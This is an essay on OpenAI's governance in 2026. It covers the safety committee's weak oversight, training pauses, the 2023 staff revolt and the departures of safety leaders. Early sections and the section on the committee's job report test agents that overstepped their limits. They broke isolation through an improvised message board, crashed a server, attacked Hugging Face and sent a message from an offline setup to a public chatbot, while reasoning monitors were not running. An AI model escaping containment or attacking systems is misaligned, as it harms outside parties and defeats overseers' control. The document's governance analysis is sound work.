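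OpenAI had several warnings. Not For Private Gain's account, which draws largely on the company's own disclosures, begins on 12 May, when agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other started using an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed the board that month but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The company realized that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face made it public.

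Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. If its members knew in June and let the tests continue, they badly misjudged the danger. If they did not know, their veto was useless. The second seems more likely, because the employees closest to the tests had not recognized how serious the problem was. Altman need not have hidden anything, since a committee that depends on management for information will not learn of problems that management has missed.

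The committee's best-known power, to halt releases, was also of little help because the models caused the damage in testing, before any release. Its authority extends to development, so it could have intervened, but employees were deciding within days whether to continue a test or restart a server. Part-time directors cannot approve each of those decisions. They can set rules in advance, such as requiring monitoring software to run on every test of a dangerous model. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

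OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. That is a proper job for a safety committee, but this one has a stake in the findings, since a full investigation would have to cover why its own oversight had not prevented the attack. In early September, Сизов's article noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety. His silence leaves outsiders with no evidence that the committee did much, but it does not mean that the committee did nothing, since directors facing official investigations have good legal reasons to keep quiet.

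### The release of Astra

The committee soon faced a more conventional decision. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might be the first to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model within days.

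In this situation, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was improvising safeguards when it should have been following a standard it had already written.

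OpenAI has a reasonable defense. It had paused some training and testing as Astra approached the threshold, and before releasing the model it described stronger safeguards, including isolated testing and additional monitoring. The rule requires OpenAI to specify safeguards but does not say they must appear in the framework. Even so, a company that writes the standard for a model it is about to launch can easily write one the model will pass.

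An independent committee is most useful in a situation like this. Its members could have told Altman to finish the new framework before releasing Astra. Since the committee has an approval right, it presumably allowed the release, but we do not know whether it set conditions or how hard it questioned the safeguards. The decision may have been sound, but it is weak evidence about the committee's power because outsiders cannot tell a careful approval from a rubber stamp.

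### Who ordered the training pauses

OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the first pause was in late July and lasted two weeks. OpenAI announced it on 18 August. The same day, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also moved resources toward safety. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain.

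On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to work offline got a message out to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and later extended the pause to all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the stronger defenses with which the company was resuming frontier training.

Management appears to have ordered both pauses. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the September escape, in which the company wrote that "we" had stopped the run and "subsequently decided to pause" the rest. Micah Carroll, who leads part of OpenAI's preparedness work, announced on X that the models remained off. No public evidence shows that the committee ordered either pause, although "we" could include directors as well as executives.

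Five days before the September escape, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported Altman's view that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible case that people can control it. The company later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* describes this as OpenAI's own choice.

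These decisions count in Altman's favor, since stopping the company's best models is expensive and he allowed it twice. But they don't show that anyone can check him, because a check has to work against his wishes. If he could start a pause, he could probably end it too. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The promise left open whether the committee also had to be confident.

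The committee might have influenced the pauses without ordering them, for example if Altman expected its members to demand a halt and acted first. But he was also under pressure from others. Condon mentions lawmakers and technology experts who wanted AI companies to slow down, and OpenAI had just warned federal agencies that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on their websites. We therefore cannot tell how much the committee contributed to the pauses.

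It is also uncertain whether the committee could have ordered a training pause if Altman had refused. Paragraph 11 lets it require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models". Altman's lawyers could argue that halting a release is the most the committee can require, and shutting down all frontier training goes further. The committee could answer that its authority covers development as well as release, and that its approval right extends to the company's actions on safety. The committee probably has the better argument, but the contract that would settle the matter is not public.

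OpenAI now has a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which would make a pause much easier to carry out. But the employees who operate the system work for Altman, and if the committee ordered a pause against his wishes, they would have to decide whose instructions to follow.

### Whether the committee can do its job

The September escape also shows how hard the committee's work is. OpenAI had prepared a safety case for its training (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable). The argument rested on the false assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. A director could have read the whole document carefully and approved it in good faith, because finding the mistake would have required somebody to test the network.

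The committee does not appear to have its own staff to check OpenAI's work. All its members are part-time directors, and the staff the Foundation was known to have hired by September worked on its grants and general operations, according to Not For Private Gain. The members may get help privately from OpenAI's employees, who know the systems well, but those employees would be checking the work of managers who control their careers.

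Altman may not be to blame for this shortage. Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could therefore ask for its own engineers and access to the test systems, and the company could not refuse on its own authority. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, but they have had the power to provide staff since October 2025.

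The company's own safety testers may have become weaker too. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed. If the newspaper was right, the committee lost one of its main sources of information in the same month as the Hugging Face attack.

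Outside experts could fill part of the gap. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed had written to the committee, among others, urging the company to keep its promise to admit such assessors. The assessors would help the committee most if they could report directly to it. If their findings went through management first, the committee would still depend on the people it is supposed to check.

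The committee's expertise improved considerably on 9 September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined it. At OpenAI, he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models on people's judgments of their answers. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on how to tell whether a model could threaten its developers.

In his statement on joining, Christiano wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His main reasons were that AI may soon do AI research by itself, which could make progress too fast for people to manage, and that companies train their agents to maximize reward, which may teach the agents to resist human control and hide the evidence. He put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over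 three years, but stressed that these were subjective estimates. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", including by slowing development where necessary.

By mid-November he was more worried. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he said of some of the labs' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now." Few company directors have said anything like this about their own industry. The remark also gives outsiders a rare chance to compare what a committee member wants with what OpenAI does.

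If OpenAI continues that work, the committee may have decided that it has no authority over this kind of research, or Christiano, who cannot use the veto alone, may have failed to persuade his colleagues. He could still resign and explain why, which would be very awkward for Altman given Christiano's reputation, particularly before OpenAI sells shares to the public. That threat may give him more influence than his vote does.

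## Whether the staff would side with him again

In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign unless the board brought Altman back. The directors had the votes to keep him out, but they gave way a day later. If employees would do the same again, the number of directors' votes needed to dismiss him matters much less.

### What the letter demanded

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the employees' letter in full. The signers demanded that the board reinstate Altman and Greg Brockman and appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and that every existing director resign. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and follow the two men to Microsoft, which had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. They promised to do so "imminently", but because they wrote "may", none of them had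 committed to leaving.

An employee who distrusted Altman could have signed the letter without contradicting herself, because the signers wrote almost nothing about him. They did not praise his leadership or deny that he had misled the board. They called the directors incompetent and complained that they had never given "any written evidence" for their allegations, had replaced Mira Murati as interim chief executive after two days, and had told executives that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

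The number of employees who signed the letter threatening to quit rose quickly on Monday 20 November. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported an early figure of 505 from the journalist Kara Swisher. Silicon Republic (2023) counted 599 signatures on the published letter, and Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725. By the end of the day, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Swisher gave the total staff as 700, but measured against 770, support rose from 66% to 97%.

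Unlike most strikers, the employees had senior managers on their side. Their letter credits OpenAI's "leadership team" with proposing that the directors resign. At one meeting, Murati and other executives had told the directors that they would quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. In *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, Fortune's editor-in-chief, Shontell (2023), wrote that she understood a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter, though she didn't say how she knew. Murati's name was at the top, so signing was the safe choice for anyone who wanted to stay on good terms with management.

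The signers got most of what they asked for, though Hurd did not join the board and Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

### Why people signed

Many employees stood to make a lot of money. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, was leading a tender offer for their equity at a valuation of $86 billion. In the previous tender offer, employees had sold rights to OpenAI's future profits at a price that implied a valuation of roughly $27 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*. The new offer was due to close at the beginning of December, but the buyers had not yet wired any money, and Shontell thought the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman.

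Equity also made up most of many employees' pay. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarized Business Insider's interviews with current and former staff soon after the crisis. Base salaries typically started at $300,000, and a typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years, or $500,000 a year. One employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive but that millions of dollars were at stake. These people spoke anonymously and Sohail reports them secondhand, but they were admitting to a selfish motive, which people seldom invent about themselves.

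Employees' loyalty to Altman is hard to separate from their financial interests. Lawyers at Foley & Lardner pointed out that he had raised $13 billion for the company and used his connections to arrange the tender offer. Employees therefore had good financial reasons to trust him. But Brockman, three senior researchers and dozens of other staff had resigned by the end of Friday, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Microsoft did not offer anyone a job until Sunday, so they left without knowing where they would go, probably out of loyalty or anger rather than for money.

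Ilya Sutskever gave a different reason under oath in May 2026. He said he had supported Altman's return because he thought OpenAI would not survive otherwise, according to *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026). The Observer reported that he called his change of side a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. In court he still described Altman's conduct as "not conducive to any grand goal".

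Sutskever also had a lot of money at risk. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) put his stake at about $7 billion by the time of the trial. In his deposition he said that on the Saturday after the dismissal he had not been worried about losing his equity. He had an interest in saying so, but his answer is easier to believe because he had just voted for the dismissal, which put that equity in danger.

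The 747 signatures don't measure how many employees trusted Altman. Murati and Sutskever had done more than anyone else inside the company to build the case against him, and both signed. They had discussed removing him "for a long time", Reuters reported, and Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. She was the first to sign, because she feared that OpenAI would fall apart.

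Some people signed the letter because their colleagues expected it. Employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign, and The Irish Times reported that staff had pressed Sutskever all weekend to change his position. Once 747 names were on the list, anyone at OpenAI could have worked out who the other 23 were. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner refused to sign, and OpenAI later dismissed him. The newsletter writer Zvi, who summarized Aschenbrenner's account in *OpenAI #8*, warned that it was only one side of the story. The account does not prove that OpenAI dismissed him for refusing, but an employee who hears of it might hesitate to leave her name off the next letter.

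The directors made all these pressures stronger by saying so little, which left employees inclined to support them with no facts to offer their colleagues. OpenAI's management learned of the dismissal from the public announcement. At a hurried staff meeting afterwards, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether it was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", according to Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues. Management then described the dispute as a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board rather than a matter of safety or business practices.

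A full explanation might not have saved the board's decision. Murati knew the complaints better than almost anyone and still signed the employees' letter. An explanation might have persuaded employees who were angry about the secrecy, but it would not have reassured those who thought the company was about to collapse, whether or not Altman deserved to be dismissed.

Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the removal. Of the four directors who voted for it, only he worked at OpenAI, so the other three had no better source on how the staff would react.

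### How a threat to resign defeats a legal power

The board had legal power over OpenAI's contracts, money and software, but it could not force anyone to work there. The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, whom Fortune quoted during the crisis, said the directors could legally run OpenAI forever. But if everyone left for Microsoft, he asked, "what is the point of continuing to control OpenAI?"

An example with invented numbers shows why many employees might leave a company even if most of them would prefer to stay. Suppose an employee has equity worth $2 million if all her colleagues stay, and its value falls in proportion to the share of them who leave. Another company offers her the same salary and $1 million in new equity. If half of her colleagues leave, her current equity is also worth $1 million, so she should stay if she expects fewer than half to leave, and leave if she expects more.

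| Colleagues she expects to leave | Her equity if she stays | Her equity if she leaves | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.8 million | $1 million | Stay |
| 40% | $1.2 million | $1 million | Stay |
| 50% | $1 million | $1 million | No difference |
| 66% | $0.68 million | $1 million | Leave |
| 97% | $0.06 million | $1 million | Leave |

Her colleagues are making the same calculation about her. If they all expect each other to stay, they stay and have $2 million each. If they all expect each other to leave, they leave and have $1 million each, even though they would all have preferred that everyone stay. The outcome depends on their expectations, and a public list of names is a powerful way to change those. In this example, 505 signatures out of 770 would be enough to make leaving the better choice, if readers took every signature as a real plan to go.

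An employee also risks much less by signing than by leaving. If the board gives in, she keeps her $2 million and doesn't have to move. If it refuses, she can still stay. So she has good reason to sign even if she doesn't want to work for Microsoft, which fits what employees told Business Insider. A former employee called the threat a bluff. A current employee said that nobody had wanted to work at Microsoft, and Microsoft's promise to match their pay was only verbal.

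An employee who threatens to quit as a bluff will still leave if she believes that enough of her colleagues are going. According to The Irish Times, the directors were ready on Monday to test whether people would really quit. Even if they were right that almost nobody wanted to go, they could still have lost the company.

The staff's threat to quit had no legal force. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors were a majority of the four who remained, and they could have kept Altman out. They gave way because doing so could have left the company with no staff. Such a threat works only on directors who want the company to survive. Helen Toner's view was that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, and a board whose members all shared that view would have been very hard to sway.

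In this example, a better-prepared board could arrange in advance for a buyer to pay $1.2 million for the employee's equity whatever happened. She would then do better to stay even if all her colleagues left, so she would no longer need to guess what they would do. But it would be hard to find a buyer who would promise this without knowing how the dismissal would turn out. It would be cheaper to have senior researchers announce on the first day that they were staying.

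Real employees also care about their colleagues, their managers and the work itself. If fifty leading researchers left OpenAI, everyone else's equity might fall much further than the example assumes, and many more people would have reason to follow. Altman's supporters would therefore not need 97% of the staff to defeat a board.

### What has changed since 2023

OpenAI is now much larger. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count of 10,473 people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn on 28 July 2026. The figure is rough, because LinkedIn profiles are often out of date, but it is more than 13 times the staff of 2023. Even if nobody had left since then, over nine-tenths of these people would have joined after the 2023 letter.

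The newcomers did not live through that weekend, and most have probably never worked closely with Altman, so they may feel less personal loyalty to him than the 770 did. But they chose to join a company he was running after his dismissal had made the complaints about him famous, and several of his best-known critics have left. Reaching 97% today would also take more than 10,000 signatures. People who hardly know each other will find it harder to judge what everyone else will do, which could slow a revolt or worsen a panic.

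Employees have more money at stake than in 2023. CBS News reported in May 2026 that OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, almost ten times the valuation in the Thrive offer. Sutskever's stake gained about $2 billion in the six months before he testified. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. An employee who has already sold enough to be rich has less financial reason to rescue Altman, but can also better afford to resign.

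The timing of a dismissal could matter as much as the sums. In the months before OpenAI lists its shares, thousands of employees would again be waiting, as they were in November 2023, for a payday that a leadership crisis could delay or cancel. Directors who wanted to dismiss Altman would probably do better to wait until employees could sell their shares freely. After a listing, staff could also judge the damage quickly from the share price. A fast recovery, like Nvidia's after Jensen Huang resigned, could calm people who feared a collapse, though a steep fall would frighten them.

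OpenAI's employees had many other offers in 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, promised to match the pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and invited staff whose US visas might be affected. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection, wrote "Come run with us!" An investor told the Financial Times that rivals were "crawling all over" OpenAI's staff.

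OpenAI's employees have more places to go than they did in 2023. Anthropic had 5,567 people on LinkedIn in July 2026, and some of the laboratories competing for researchers did not exist in 2023. One is Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion in its last funding round, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. Another is Thinking Machines, where John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is chief scientist. These companies make a threat to resign more believable, because good researchers can be confident of finding work, but they would not necessarily help Altman. In 2023 Microsoft offered to take everyone, so employees could leave together and keep working for him. If they went to half a dozen different competitors instead, OpenAI would suffer just as much and Altman would have no company to return to.

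The staff seem unlikely to revolt almost unanimously today, as they did in 2023. A smaller revolt might still be enough to reverse a removal, particularly if it included the heads of research and came just before the listing.

### When employees have pressed management

OpenAI's employees have also put pressure on the company's leaders, with mixed results. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After the news site Vox revealed this, Altman apologized and said he had not known about the threat to people's equity. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from the agreement.

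OpenAI's leaders made a real retreat within days. But much of the visible pressure came from former employees and journalists, and every current employee had a personal interest in the outcome, since nearly all of them would leave one day. The episode suggests that OpenAI's leaders will give way quickly when staff fear for their equity, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so over safety.

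The agreements also show that equity can keep employees quiet as well as move them to act. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking about the risks of their employers' work. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for giving few details, as one would expect if the agreements were working. Six of the eleven signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The group was too small to threaten the company's ability to operate.

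A much larger group signed Pacing the Frontier, the petition of 28 July 2026, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow down automated AI research. That day the GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) with 1,134 signatures, 330 of them from OpenAI. By evening OpenAI's total was 350, or 3.3% of its LinkedIn headcount, compared with 9.8% at Anthropic and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind together. OpenAI's total later reached 394, still under 4%.

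The petition's signers wanted governments to be able to slow AI development later. They were not protesting against Altman or asking OpenAI to slow down at once. The company endorsed the petition, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, Fortune (2026) reported. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed. Altman said on a podcast after the Hugging Face attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees risked little by signing something their employer supported, yet 267 of the first 1,134 signers across all the companies withheld their names.

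Some OpenAI employees went further than the petition in the comments they published with it. Leo Gao wrote that the world was in "a deadly race" and that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Micah Carroll thought governments might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. If Altman refused to slow down when the company's own researchers thought it necessary, employees like these would be the most likely to oppose him.

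By November the worry had spread to the release of particular models. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Axios does not say how many of the employees work at OpenAI, or whether any of them would resign over the issue. Altman had himself held back a model that autumn, so they may not yet see him as an opponent.

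Employees who wanted to stop a release would find it much harder to use the threat to quit that worked in 2023. The 747 who signed then were asking the board to restore the value of everyone's equity, and each new signature made the threat more frightening. Employees who joined a walkout over safety would be giving up money. In the example above, if 4% of the staff left, an employee who stayed would still have equity worth $1.92 million, so joining them would cost her $920,000. Most of her colleagues would have the same reason to stay. The protesters would have to rely on being hard to replace, and a group that included Pachocki and Chen might well be.

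The board's reason for dismissing Altman could decide whose side the most valuable employees take. If the directors could show that he had overruled his own researchers to release a dangerous model, some of those researchers might threaten to quit unless he left. If they dismissed him over a conflict of interest a few months before the listing, they would probably face another letter like the one in 2023.

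## What the departures of dissenting leaders changed

Some of the people best placed to oppose Altman from inside OpenAI have left. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, who supplied much of the case that the board relied on to dismiss him in 2023, both left in 2024, and several heads of safety teams have left since. Hardly any of them had the power to overrule him, but some saw his decisions up close and were senior enough for directors to believe them.

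### The leaders who left in 2024

Sutskever's only formal power over Altman was his vote on the board, which he gave up in the deal of November 2023. When he resigned as chief scientist in May 2024, OpenAI lost a critic who could only advise and object. Jakub Pachocki replaced him. Sutskever founded a competing laboratory, and by January 2025 he had not publicly criticized OpenAI's approach to safety, according to Nolan (2025).

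Jan Leike resigned immediately after Sutskever announced his departure, Fortune (2024) reported. The two had led Superalignment, a team OpenAI set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Leike could decide what the team studied but not stop a product launch. He left in open protest, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team.

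On 25 September 2024, Murati, the chief technology officer, announced that she was leaving, as did two senior researchers. She said she wanted time to explore on her own, and later founded the AI company Thinking Machines. The board probably lost more when she left than when Leike did. She knew how Altman treated his executives and had already served as interim chief executive, so the directors lost both a source of information about him and a possible replacement.

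Other possible replacements left in 2026. Fidji Simo, the chief executive of applications, stepped down in July because of illness. Brad Lightcap, who had been both finance chief and operating chief, left in August to start something new. Business Insider counted 12 executives who left that year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Simo and Lightcap did not leave in protest, but their departures make Altman harder to replace. Nvidia's board had a long-serving finance chief ready when Jensen Huang resigned. OpenAI's directors would have to consider Greg Brockman, who quit in sympathy with Altman in 2023, a research leader such as Pachocki, or an outsider.

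### The safety leaders and their teams

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's work on AGI readiness until October 2024. He could advise the company but not block its decisions. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he said he would work on AI policy from outside because he thought AI was unlikely to be as safe as possible without a concerted effort. He also called OpenAI "an exciting place for many kinds of work to happen", so his departure was hardly a protest. OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team when he left.

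OpenAI had created another team, Mission Alignment, that September to promote its stated mission. It disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned in July. With seven people and no say over releases, the team was never much of an obstacle to Altman. As chief futurist, Achiam had even less to do with the company's daily decisions.

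Johannes Heidecke's departure that month mattered more. As head of safety systems since 2024, he had overseen the tests of how dangerous OpenAI's models might be. He could not veto a release, but he could have warned the Safety Advisory Group or the directors about one. He left after a reorganization that put the safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems.

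Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the merger would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. His argument is reasonable, since a team that first sees a model just before launch has little chance to change it. Critics replied that safety staff who report to a research leader have less independence and less power to delay a product. Much depends on how Glaese weighs safety objections against the research schedule, which she is now also responsible for.

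The fourth team was Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether it still exists, but they agree that separate senior staff now handle biological, cyber and other risks. OpenAI told The Next Web that these staff all report to Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, stayed at the company to study AI that improves itself.

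Putting risk experts in the teams that build the models may help them notice problems sooner, and may stop a central office from filing warnings without acting on them. But under the old arrangement, one team was responsible for the overall judgment, and directors knew whom to ask about it. OpenAI still slowed the development of Astra in August, after the team's reported breakup.

Critics sometimes make these closures look more deliberate than the evidence allows. OpenAI closed two of the four teams in 2024, a year before the recapitalization, and the Financial Times dated the breakup of Preparedness, the last to close, to the end of July, after the attack on Hugging Face. The *OpenAI Report Card* counts all four as closed since the recapitalization and places the last closure just before the attack.

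The clearest protest since Leike's came from David Robinson, who had led transparency work on the safety team and spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He could influence what the public learned about a model but had no authority to hold one back. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care. He blamed the culture rather than a missing rule, and wanted the rigor that nuclear plants require. OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

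Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported that Robinson praised his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices. If he is right, OpenAI still employs people who would object to a dangerous decision, though they may lack the time or authority to influence it.

### How much ordinary turnover explains

AI researchers change jobs often, whoever runs their company. *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) reports that three top executives left Murati's start-up in January 2026 and that OpenAI quickly hired them. Fortune (2026) pointed out that young laboratories may struggle to secure enough chips and have few products, which are good reasons to return to a larger company. Musk's xAI lost senior people in February 2026. Tech Brew (2026) did not consider turnover at big technology companies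 abnormal, but it thought so many prominent exits in a short time pointed to an ethical problem.

Some of the changes in OpenAI's safety leadership also look like normal succession. Lilian Weng ran safety systems before Heidecke and left to join Thinking Machines. Heidecke held the job for two years, and his replacement, Jain, already led safety teams. Chen explained that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster and therefore had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Gizmodo joked that a head of safety at OpenAI "is pretty much always leaving", but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that the reorganization was meant to hide cuts to safety procedures.

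When the New Yorker asked Altman why so many safety researchers had left, he said that his "vibes" did not fit well with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. The remark was casual, but it suggests that ordinary turnover does not explain every departure, and that some researchers left because they disagreed with him about safety, not only because another company offered more money.

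Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. He was not a neutral observer, having resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the rest of the company. His estimate also predates a lot of hiring, including that of Jasmine Wang, who joined in 2025 from the UK's AI Security Institute to help lead work on safety cases. OpenAI could fill posts like hers, but a newcomer needs time to build the trust that Sutskever had with directors in 2023.

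Some of the successors have also voiced concerns. Pachocki and Chen both signed the petition to pace AI development, and Pachocki has said he wants to prevent a race toward models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. Koch (2026) pointed out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its own documentation describes as harder to monitor. Pachocki may have supported the release for other reasons. If he opposed it, his position as chief scientist was not enough to stop it.

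### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a declining organization by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. Either may push the organization to improve, but exit can also undermine voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. If the most demanding parents at a weak public school move their children to a private one, the public school still has its funding, and its managers hear fewer complaints. Some managers may prefer this. Hirschman wrote, in a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, that those in power can benefit from offering a way out to "those whose voice might be uncomfortable".

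OpenAI differs from the school in that a researcher who leaves may strengthen a competitor, which harms the company. But the harm is large only if many people leave at once or the person who leaves is very hard to replace. In November 2023, 747 employees threatened to leave together, and the board gave way. When safety leaders resign months apart, OpenAI can replace each of them or close the team. A leader who threatens to resign may win a concession, but she loses that leverage once she resigns.

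Kokotajlo thought the departures had affected those who stayed. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research on AGI's risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. But hundreds of employees still signed the 2026 petition, and some added comments much blunter than the petition itself. The departures seem to have removed senior people who could take a complaint to the board, but not everyone willing to complain.

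Outsiders should also learn from departures that something is wrong, but at OpenAI they learned slowly. Leike's one sentence about shiny products was memorable but gave no example that a director or regulator could investigate. The 2024 open letter on whistleblowing was also vague. Platformer noted that Kokotajlo, one of the letter's organizers, made only one specific complaint in the accompanying news coverage, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it.

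Sutskever and Murati, the best-informed of the leaders who left, revealed the least by choice. They were free to speak after leaving, but they had businesses to run and little to gain from a public fight with Altman. The public learned the details of Sutskever's memo and Murati's complaints about Altman because lawyers questioned them both under oath in Musk's lawsuit. Murati has since warned publicly that the governance of AI is falling behind the models' abilities, a much more general complaint than those in her testimony.

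Former employees had more success when they took their complaints to people with legal power. In spring 2025, a group of them urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to halt OpenAI's restructuring and ensure that the nonprofit kept control, Fortune reported. A few weeks later, OpenAI gave up its plan to end that control. The attorneys general were already investigating, and the former employees were one of several sources of pressure, but the former employees could explain from experience why the nonprofit's control mattered.

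Leaving can also give a critic more power later. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, now has a vote on the safety committee, and no employee does. But his return took five years and came only when OpenAI needed a second director who would serve solely on the Foundation's board.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. None was senior enough to overrule Altman, but their case matters because of whom they talked to. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, while it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Balesni also worked on that investigation, and had been talking to directors and senior executives about an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, so that people can catch signs of misconduct.

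OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not say what they were. On 9 October it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

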